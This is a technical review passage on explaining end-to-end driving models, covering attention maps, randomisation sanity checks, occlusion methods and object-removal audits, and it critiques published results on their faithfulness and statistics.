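The data came from three sources and totaled about 16 hours, or more than 1.2 million frames, mostly of daytime highway driving in clear weather. The table gives the average steering error on test data. The ranges cover two networks without attention and three settings of a penalty that spreads attention more widely.

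| Dataset | Hours | Error without attention | Error with attention | Blobs the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 7 | 2.54–2.58° | 2.44–2.56° | 62% |
| Hyundai centre at Berkeley | 1 | 1.27–1.57° | 1.18–1.25° | 58% |
| Udacity | 8 | 4.12–4.15° | 4.15–4.19° | not reported |

Attention therefore cost almost nothing in accuracy. The filter itself can't affect accuracy, since it changes only the map that people see. Its result is the striking one: more than half of the blobs did nothing detectable to the steering. (These are shares of the number of blobs, not of the attention weight or the image area.)

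Kim and Canny don't regard this as a defect, because an attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, such as foliage where road signs often stand, so that later layers can work out what it is. That seems right, and it is also a good reason not to present the raw map as an explanation.

The filter masks one blob at a time, so it may delete both of two lane lines if either is enough to steer by. It may also keep a blob that doesn't matter, because the black patch used as a mask can disturb the steering simply by looking strange. It never tests regions with little attention, so it can't find influences that the map missed. The paper also describes the test in two ways, as an effect on the output and as a loss of prediction accuracy. If the code measures the loss of accuracy, a billboard that pulls the car off course would count as spurious, because masking it improves the steering.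 The paper gives no threshold for either version.

### Attention compared with removing objects

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, checked for missed influences as well as spurious ones. They used PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a list of nearby objects and a road map instead of camera images, so deleting a car leaves no black patch. They deleted each object in turn in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded how the plan changed.

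An object counted as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Listing the same objects in a different order can also change the model's plan, so the thresholds are set high, at the 99th percentile of those changes.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention alone, combining the weights in three ways. The first averages the weights in the last layer. The second adds up the weights from all eight layers. The third, attention rollout, multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information through the network, accounting for residual connections. In each case, they ranked the objects by attention and kept those above the first sharp drop.

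None of the three found all the relevant objects. A looser cut-off found more of them but also included many objects that had little or no effect, and a stricter one did the reverse. The last-layer weights, which are widely used, did worst on both counts. Attention worked well on straight roads with a single lane in each direction, and less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where an explanation would be more useful.

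The high thresholds make attention look somewhat less accurate than it is, since an object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant. But they don't explain why attention missed objects that did count as relevant. Deleting objects one at a time also hides redundancy here, as it does in Kim and Canny's filter.

Earlier evidence that PlanT's attention identifies the objects it reacts to was indirect. The model's developers gave a rule-based driver only the object to which PlanT paid the most attention, and checked whether that driver avoided collisions. This test can show that the object was worth reacting to, but not that PlanT reacted to it.

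A common objection to attention maps is that they may come from a part of the network that doesn't show what evidence the planner uses. For example, a map of how image patches exchange information may not reflect what the planner later takes from them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez avoided the simplest form of this problem by using only attention from the output tokens that set PlanT's speed and path, but the mismatch remained. The objection is stronger for camera models that also receive speed and a route command, because a map drawn over the image cannot show reliance on either.

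Raw attention may do better in other tasks. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) use it to explain a multi-camera object detector, with less computation than gradient methods need, and evaluate the maps by perturbing the input. But a detector's output for one car should depend mostly on the pixels that show that car, while a planner has to weigh the car against everything else in the scene.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

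A map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. A map can have either property without the other. For example, if a network steers by tree shadows, a map that highlights the lane lines is plausible but not faithful, while a faithful map highlights the shadows and looks wrong.

When an attention map looks wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the map or the driving model failed. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) shows maps from a driving model that mostly give "plausible visual evidence" for slowing or stopping, but some under-weight important cues. In one kind of failure, a car about to turn right should have checked both ways. The paper acknowledges that the explanation may be at fault rather than the driving.

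Models can be trained to produce plausible attention maps. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* adds a training penalty when the last layer's attention differs from a mask of vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. With 14 hours of training data, the penalty raised the share of completed routes in an unfamiliar town from 41% to 79% and made the maps readable. In one example, both the original and the guided model brake for a pedestrian, but only the guided model's map makes the braking look sensible. That map is weak evidence that the pedestrian caused the braking, because the penalty trains the model to attend to pedestrians whether or not they affect its driving.

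Overlap scores put a number on plausibility. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a single-camera model called TCP with an extra term that encourages its feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. They then compared heat maps with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. If S is the set of highlighted pixels and G the set of pixels inside the boxes, their three scores are:

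- intersection over union: |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- ground-truth coverage, the share of the boxes that the map covers: |G ∩ S| / |G|
- saliency coverage, the share of the map that falls in the boxes: |G ∩ S| / |S|

In all four simulated towns, overall ground-truth coverage rose from 0.06–0.09 to 0.27–0.33. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn take this as a sign of stronger focus on the objects that matter. They say the other two scores stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 because the objects are small and the model uses features outside the boxes.

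A simpler explanation is that the new maps are larger. A map that highlights the whole image would get a perfect ground-truth coverage of 1. For any one image, dividing ground-truth coverage by saliency coverage gives |S| / |G|, the size of the map relative to the boxes. If ground-truth coverage triples and saliency coverage stays the same, the highlighted area has tripled. This is only a rough inference because the published scores are rounded averages, but the maps' overlap with other regions supports it. Their intersection over union with the road surface rose from about 0.02 to between 0.30 and 0.41, and their overlap with the pavement rose too. Comparing maps of equal area would show whether size explains the higher score.

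The new model drove better, with a driving score of 61.9 compared with 53.1 for the original and a quarter as many red-light violations per kilometre. However, the extra training term could have improved the driving and changed the maps independently. Another test correlated the amount of saliency with the steering signal. For the branch that outputs controls directly, the correlation was 0.122 for the new model and −0.223 for the original. Saliency therefore explains 1.5% of the variance in the new model and 5.0% in the original, more than three times as much, but the paper reports this ratio in reverse.

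Overlap scores are useful once another test has shown that a map is faithful. If a faithful map barely touches a pedestrian in the car's path, an engineer should worry. Without that other test, a high score only shows that the map resembles what a person would have drawn. As Mirzaie and Rosenhahn acknowledge, not every box matters to every decision. For example, a parked car on a side street also gets a box.

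### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should at least change if we destroy what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps do this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised them, then compared maps from those networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

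Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. These outlines seem meaningful to people because they follow the edges of objects.

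With integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, so the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But with the signs ignored, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. This happens because the formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, lane paint with a brightness of 0.9 would score three times as high as asphalt with a brightness of 0.3, even if random weights gave both the same typical slope. A map that highlights lane markings may therefore owe much of its appearance to the paint being white.

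Some maps are bound to fail the first stage. VisualBackProp doesn't use PilotNet's fully connected layers, so randomising them leaves its map unchanged. Cultrera and colleagues' attention weights are computed before the layers that produce the steering angle, so randomising those layers doesn't change the weights. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compute their maps from the image encoder's features alone, so randomising later layers has no effect on them either.

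Several replies have qualified the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task and the data. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to distinguish between them. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation, though the outcome also depended on how the random weights were drawn. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes limitations of the test and argues against using it as a main criterion for ranking or discarding methods.

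The randomization test has two weaknesses. A map of pure noise, redrawn each time, passes perfectly. And when only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers still respond to lane lines as they were trained to, so even a faithful map may keep some of its structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair. Grad-CAM, for example, passes but can still cancel out two lane lines that steer the car in opposite directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test only as a complementary diagnostic, as is typical of careful current practice.

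Randomisation has since reached models closer to driving. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, used heat maps to test whether a model uses the same evidence in a real scene and its simulated copy. They drew maps for three driving-perception models, one of which predicts steering, by searching for a small change to the image that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change most score highest. To check their measure, they planted a known mechanism in a test case and confirmed that the measure detected it where a comparison of outputs did not. Passing such a test means more than passing a randomisation test, because the right answer is known. Across ten image generators,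 similar outputs were at best a weak sign that a model was using similar evidence.

### Testing the story drawn from a map

Even a faithful map shows only where the input matters. People infer why it matters, and that inference needs its own test. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed papers on game-playing agents and found 46 claims across 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain behaviour. Only three of those claims came with any further experiment.

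They then tested three such explanations on agents that play Atari games, using versions of the games whose state they could edit directly. The game redraws the whole screen after an edit, which avoids the seams and blank patches of edited images.

Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The claim is that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. The tunnel was salient, but when the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the saliency did not follow consistently and depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

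In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Altering the score made the agent play worse, to varying degrees, so the agent did depend on it. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way whether the score was normal, frozen or random, so the map didn't show how the agent depended on the score.

The third story, which Atrey and colleagues had themselves formed from watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach. This would suggest that the agent watches for nearby danger. But they found almost no relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away made no real difference.

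"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are good for exploring an agent's behavior and poor for explaining it. I think part of the fault lies in how people interpret the maps. In Breakout, the map may have accurately depicted an agent that never learned about tunnels in general, and the mistake was to infer that it had. Either way, the remedy is to state a claim that could turn out false, then test it by changing the scene. For a driving model, "the lead car is salient" might become "the model tracks the gap to the lead car and brakes when it shrinks". An engineer can test that in a simulator by moving the lead car closer, with its brake lights switched off to rule out the possibility that the model is reacting to them instead.

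Memory adds a difficulty in driving that these agents did not have. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory. If an engineer deletes a lead car halfway through a drive, the model's earlier frames still show the car, and its own recent braking is still consistent with a car ahead.

### Unusual maps as a warning

A heat map can help predict when a driving model will fail, even if it doesn't explain the model's decisions. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error and found that it did better from saliency maps than from camera images. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a monitor that needs no examples of failure. Its "attention maps" are heat maps from explanation methods, not necessarily attention weights.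 The monitor scores how unusual each map is and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

The score can be as simple as the average pixel value of the map, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Another option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input and rebuilds unfamiliar maps poorly. Stocco and colleagues report that, in simulation, ThirdEye predicted 98% of misbehaviours, up to three seconds ahead, and outperformed an established failure predictor. Bad weather, poor lighting and deliberately damaged driving models caused the failures.

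That result doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because an alarm only has to go off before the car fails. Fog, for example, removes edges from the image, so a monitor built on an edge detector might detect the fog too.

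## Occlusion: covering regions and removing objects

The most direct way to find out whether part of an image matters is to cover it and run the model again. Kim and Canny did this to clean up an attention map. Repeating this across the whole image produces a heat map without an attention map or access to the network's weights or gradients. It takes many more runs of the model than computing a gradient does, and the result depends on what replaces the covered part.

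### Sliding a square across the image

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs to check whether a classifier was using the object itself or only its surroundings. For a driving model, the procedure looks like this:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the output, such as the steering angle.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square, run the model again, and record how far the output moved.
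3. Shift the square by a few pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
4. Give each pixel the average change caused by the squares that covered it.

A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions along each side of a 224-by-224-pixel image, which makes 441 runs of the model. With six cameras producing images of that size, explaining a single moment of driving would take 2,646 runs.

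The size of the square also matters. A square that completely hides a distant traffic light may cover only a wheel of the truck ahead, so the model can still react to the rest of the truck. Covering one place at a time also misses redundant cues. Under the braking rule min(1, r + l), the red light and the lead car's brake lights both score 0 because either one alone is enough for full braking.

### Covering random combinations

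*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers many randomly chosen places at once. To make one mask for a 224-pixel image, it draws a 7 × 7 grid and keeps or drops each cell with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 pixels and cuts out a 224-pixel window at a random position. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the dropped areas. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable, and the smooth enlargement avoids hard edges.

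After N masked runs, the score of pixel p is

S(p) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p)

where I is the image, Mᵢ the i-th mask, f the model's output, and E[M] the average mask value, here ½. Apart from the blurring at the edges of the cells, this is the model's average output over the masks that keep pixel p, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and still found some of the maps noisy.

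RISE does find redundant cues. Under min(1, r + l), every mask that keeps the red light gives full braking, so the red light scores 1, and so do the brake lights. A tree that the model ignores scores ¾, because three quarters of the masks keep at least one of the two cues. Since irrelevant regions don't score 0, the useful measure is how far a region's score exceeds theirs, which is ¼ for each cue here. The gap is also ¼ under the averaging rule (r + l)/2 and the product rule r × l, so RISE, like Shapley values, doesn't distinguish the three cars.

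### The patch is also an object

Covering part of the road with a grey square can produce misleading scores, because a driving model has learned to avoid obstacles and may mistake the square for one. If the square makes the model brake on an empty street, the empty asphalt under it gets a high score. The opposite error can occur when the model is already braking for a pedestrian. If it treats the square covering the pedestrian as another obstacle, it keeps braking, and the pedestrian scores close to zero.

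This effect can be strong in image classifiers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a standard convolutional network labelled the results a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. With a quarter of an image blacked out, the network's answers were largely unrelated to the picture. The paper also tried eight fill colours with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many partly covered copies of an image. Explanations made with different colours agreed little more than random ones would. Covering the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the network's answer no faster than covering random regions.

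Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

Several remedies exist, but none is complete. With a transformer, an investigator can leave out the tokens for some patches instead of painting over them. This largely removed the bias in the classifiers that *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* tested. However, a planner that copies camera features into a fixed map of the road still needs some value for the places those patches would have filled. Retraining the network on images with missing patches also helped, but the results then describe the retrained network rather than the one in the car.

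Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, so that the outputs for covered images match those for complete images as closely as possible. They tested it only on medical data. A comparable correction for a planner would measure how much random patches slow the car on average and subtract that amount. It would not help when a patch is exactly where a pedestrian would stand. A simple check for any occlusion result is to cover equally large pieces of empty road at the same distance and see whether the car reacts just as much.

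### Scoring a map by deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two now-standard scores for comparing heat maps. The deletion score is computed by removing pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and running the model after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the share of the image removed. With a good map the output drops early, so lower is better. The insertion score is computed by starting from a heavily blurred image and restoring the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. For a planner, the curve has to plot how closely the new trajectory matches the original one.

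For example, an image might have four regions that contribute 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to an output of 1. A map that ranks them correctly gives the deletion curve 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, with an area of 0.2. A map that ranks them backwards gives 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0, with an area of 0.8.

Both scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict a balloon, so they start from a blurred image. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking by deletion score changed with the fill. They prove that this happens even for a linear model, whose output is Σ wᵢxᵢ plus a constant. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input score best. Adding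 random noise instead changes the output by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so the plain gradient scores best.

Rankings by insertion score were much steadier, but this was because 80% of that score came from images far from anything in the network's training data. None of the fills that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Painting in a plausible background didn't solve this either.

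### Searching six cameras for what the plan depends on

The most thorough use of occlusion on driving planners comes from Yang and colleagues, who explain a whole trajectory across six cameras. Their score for a set of regions S combines the two distances introduced earlier:

F(S) = λ₁ × (−‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖) + λ₂ × ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

The first term measures sufficiency and the second necessity, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance them. The search then goes as follows:

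1. Divide every camera image into superpixels, small patches of similar colour whose borders tend to follow the edges of things, and put the patches from all six cameras into one pool.
2. Merge neighbouring superpixels into groups.
3. Start with nothing selected. At each step, try every remaining group and add the one that raises F the most.
4. Rank the superpixels inside each group in the same way, with all the groups ranked above it already selected.
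5. Give each superpixel a score equal to the rise in F when it was added.

In the braking example, with both weights set to 1 and a baseline of 0, each cue raises F by 1 under all three rules. The two terms do separate the rules if an engineer looks at them individually:

| Braking rule | First cue added: sufficiency, necessity | Second cue added: sufficiency, necessity |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, r + l) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
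| (r + l) / 2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| r × l | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

When either cue is enough to cause braking, showing one cue alone reproduces the braking, but removing one from the full scene changes nothing. When both cues are needed, one alone does not reproduce the braking, and removing either one stops it. Adding the effect of showing a cue alone to the effect of removing it hides this difference, as Shapley values also do, so it would be worth publishing the two effects separately.

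Grouping the regions saves time. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a method for models that describe images in text, which runs the greedy search without groups. Ranking n regions this way takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations of F, or 45,150 for 300 regions, and each evaluation needs the trajectory both with S alone and with S removed. With 30 groups of ten, it takes 465 evaluations to rank the groups and 1,650 to rank the regions within them, or 2,115 in total. However, a small but vital region, such as a distant traffic light, can end up far down the list if the rest of its group is sky.

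Yang and colleagues tested the method on UniAD and two other planners, BridgeAD and GenAD, with 1,000 samples from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. All the methods used the same regions and masked them in the same way.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
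| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

The grouped search takes a fifth to a quarter as long as EAGLE, and its scores are mostly closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's, except for its insertion score on UniAD (0.776), which is closer to RISE's. It still takes 21 minutes to explain one moment of UniAD's driving, compared with an hour and three quarters for EAGLE.

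The test's design favours both searches over RISE, because they pick regions by how well they preserve or destroy the trajectory, and the test measures the same thing with the same mask. The table shows that the searches are good at finding such regions. It can't show whether the planners treat a masked region as missing or as something strange in the road, and the paper doesn't state the fill value.

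### Whether a map can predict a bad plan

Yang and colleagues mainly asked whether the shape of a map is related to the quality of the plan. They reasoned that a planner that relies on one small area is fragile, and reduced each map to three numbers. To compute these, they took the absolute value of each pixel's score and rescaled the values to sum to 1 across all six cameras, which gave each pixel a share p.

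- Attribution entropy is −Σ p log p. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the total.
- Within-camera spatial variance is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre in each camera image, with more weight on cameras that hold more of the total. It is low when the attribution sits in one spot.
- The cross-camera Gini coefficient borrows a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when all six cameras hold equal shares and rises as one or two of them dominate.

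They then used these numbers to predict the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned path and the path the human drove. They also used them to predict whether the planned path would overlap an obstacle in the recording at any point. They report a rank correlation for the error and the AUROC for collisions. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colliding plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

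| Predictors | BridgeAD: error, collision | UniAD: error, collision | GenAD: error, collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three map statistics | 0.310, 0.768 | 0.299, 0.770 | 0.307, 0.765 |
| Three object-layout controls | 0.137, 0.611 | 0.034, 0.552 | 0.231, 0.635 |
| Both together | 0.369, 0.792 | 0.308, 0.773 | 0.350, 0.795 |
| Map statistics, held-out scenes | 0.298, 0.763 | 0.322, 0.782 | 0.343, 0.779 |

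A crowded street could produce both an unusual map and a bad plan, so the controls count the visible objects and measure how widely those objects spread within each camera and how unevenly across cameras. These controls predict much less than the maps do. The last row gives the average over 20 random splits, with the predictor fitted on 80% of the scenes and tested on the other 20%, and shows no loss in performance. Maps from RISE also had some predictive value, with collision AUROCs of 0.642, 0.651 and 0.728.

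The correlation with error is real, but its meaning is less clear. Entropy was the best single predictor for BridgeAD and UniAD, but for GenAD its correlation with error was only 0.035, and spatial variance was the useful predictor instead. The tables also reverse signs where necessary to make every correlation positive, so we can't tell from the tables alone whether concentrated maps go with larger errors.

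A further test added ten more controls, including the car's own speed. For UniAD, speed alone correlated with error at 0.399, better than all three map statistics together. Combining the ten controls with the map statistics raised the correlation to 0.478, so the maps do add some predictive information. For the other two planners, the ten controls appeared to have almost no predictive value, but that comparison is doubtful. On GenAD, speed alone predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.648, while the model that combined speed with the other nine controls scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, so outperforming that model is weak evidence for the maps.

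A rank correlation of 0.30 means the map statistics account for about 9% of the variation in the ranking of errors, which is enough to decide which recordings to look at first. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest tenth of held-out samples, the flagged set contained 40% to 42% of the samples with the largest errors, about four times as many as a random tenth would. But about 60% of the flagged samples were false alarms.

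The share of collision alarms that are false depends on how rare collisions are. Suppose 1 plan in 100 collides, and the risk scores of colliding and safe plans follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.77, a threshold that flags 10% of the safe plans catches about 41% of the colliding ones. Out of 10,000 plans, this threshold would produce about 41 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a safety certificate.

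The correlation also doesn't show that relying on a small area causes bad plans. A difficult junction could cause both, in ways that object counts don't capture. The correlation doesn't show that the maps are faithful either, for the same reason that the ThirdEye monitor's alarms didn't.

### Removing whole objects

Superpixels are convenient units for a search, but they are awkward for answering engineers' safety questions, such as what the car would have done on the same street without the cyclist.

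*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) was an early attempt to explain a driving model's decisions by removing objects. Its method tracks every object in a video in which the car stops. For each object, it masks the object in every frame, deletes it from the model's object list and runs the model again. It then names the object whose removal most raises the model's confidence in "Go" as the reason for stopping. Masking every frame keeps a model with memory from finding the object in an earlier image. But the method always names some object, even if the car stopped for a red light.

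Image generators can now replace an object with a plausible background instead of a mask. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What Do They See?* to remove one object at a time from the front image in 210 busy nuScenes scenes, and measured how far the trajectory of Alpamayo 1 moved. The model samples its trajectories at random, so they compared the averages of several samples. Removing a bus moved the trajectory by 0.66 metres on average, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23, though they could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

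The results for individual objects are unreliable, although those averages look sensible. Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept their rank within the scene. Of the objects in the top three, 39.7% stayed there. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. But random variation between runs would produce the same instability, and the paper reports no control that could separate the two explanations, such as repainting an empty piece of road. Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human one in 49.3% of cases, which is close to chance and also looks like noise.

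Panda and colleagues also blanked all the other cameras and gave the model a single still image. This input was unusual for the model, so the results may not carry over to normal driving.

When an object is edited out of an image, traces of it can remain outside its outline, such as a shadow, a reflection in a wet road or the red glow of brake lights. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which can edit beyond the outline, scored 4.67 for removing such traces and averaged 4.61 overall. The other two tools scored 3.21 and 3.44 for removing traces. The researchers removed each object from every frame and camera that showed it, then discarded edits with visible leftovers, such as the glare of a removed car's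 taillights. They made these edits to test the reasons that models give in words, which a later section covers.

Good ratings show that people can't see the edit. A network may still pick up a slight change in texture, so the control with repainted empty road remains necessary.

Adding an object is harder than removing one. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark for edited traffic scenes, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. An inserted car must be in the right lane, have the right size, angle and lighting, and sit properly on the road. This favours starting with a recording that contains the obstacle and removing it.

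Even when an object is removed from every frame, the ego history still contains any braking the car did for it. Manalu and colleagues left that history unedited, and Gagvani and colleagues also hold past motion fixed when they use edited images to test a planner's internal features. If the planned trajectory still includes braking, the cause may be the history rather than any remaining trace of the object. Inserting an obstacle into a recording of steady driving creates the opposite mismatch, because the history contains no reaction to something that should have been visible for seconds.

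Other road users cause the same kind of problem. If we erase a broken-down lorry, the cars that steered around it still steer around an empty space, and the model may slow down because of them. In a simulator, engineers can keep the other cars on their original paths to isolate the lorry's direct effect on the model, or let them drive as they would on a clear road to measure its whole effect, including its influence through the other cars' behaviour. The two measurements can differ, so engineers should report which one they used. A simulator also keeps shadows and reflections consistent without editing, which is why Cercola and colleagues used one to build their matched pairs of obstacle scenes, but the model then has to handle rendered images.

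### Checking influence against physics

Once we know how much each object moves the plan, we still have to decide which influences are reasonable. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use physics to decide. Many planners turn each detected road user into a vector, called an agent query, and plan from the list of queries. Instead of editing images, which can leave a removed object's shadow behind, they remove one query at a time and rerun only the planning stage, which is fast. The method can't detect influences that bypass the list, such as a billboard that affects the camera features directly.

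Let rᵢ be the change in the plan when they remove agent i. They calculate:

Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ

PCRᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ)

Iᵢ is the agent's influence relative to the most influential agent in the scene. ρᵢ estimates whether the agent could physically affect the car. It combines the detector's confidence cᵢ, the agent's overlap πᵢ with the car's path, the urgency τᵢ of a possible collision, and a weight ωᵢ that is larger for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The formula's last factor raises the score if the agent's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain. Although PCR stands for physics-grounded causal reliance, a high value is bad because it means the plan depends on something that shouldn't matter. Any agent with ρᵢ of at least 0.6 gets a PCR of 0, and the audit flags agents with a PCR above 0.5.

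For example, if we ignore the last factor, a van parked well off the road with an influence of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.1 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, and the audit flags it. A lead car with an influence of 1 and a ρ of 0.8 scores 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2.

Real recordings have no labels showing which influences are spurious, so Guo and colleagues first built an artificial test with known answers. It has 400 simple scenes and a rule-based planner that brakes for real hazards. They programmed the planner to also brake for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were planted shortcuts, recall is the share of planted shortcuts that were flagged, and F1 combines the two.

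| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physically irrelevant | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PCR | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Selecting regions by high influence alone also flags real hazards, and selecting them by physical irrelevance alone flags every tree. Combining the two criteria works very well here, but the test favors the method because nearly all the planted shortcuts are beside the road, where ρ is low.

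Guo and colleagues also measure a repaired planner's stability by inserting a new physically irrelevant object and checking whether the plan changes. Deleting all the irrelevant objects would be a misleading test, because a repair that already masks exactly those objects would automatically score a perfect 1.00. On the insertion test, masking the objects flagged by PCR raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97 while hiding 13% of the objects. Masking every irrelevant object raised it to 0.99 but hid 67%.

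They then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 agent queries. Removing an agent that could physically matter changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of about 9.5. But removing the most influential irrelevant agent in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

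That last comparison is lopsided. Each frame has about 40 irrelevant agents and, on average, fewer than one that clearly matters, so the largest of about 40 values is being compared with an ordinary average. The largest of that many noisy values is often big even when most are small. Dividing by the maximum in each frame causes a related problem. Even if no agent moves the plan by more than a centimetre, the most influential one gets an influence of 1, and the audit flags it if it is beside the road.

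The physical test can also give a low score to objects that matter. A child standing still at the kerb is off the car's path and not on a collision course, so ρ is close to 0, but a careful driver would slow down. Because ρ includes the detector's confidence, it can also be low for a pedestrian directly ahead who is detected with low confidence. With a confidence of 0.3 and a class weight of 1, ρ is at most 0.3. If that pedestrian has the most influence on the plan, PCR is at least 0.7, and the proposed repair would hide the pedestrian from the planner.

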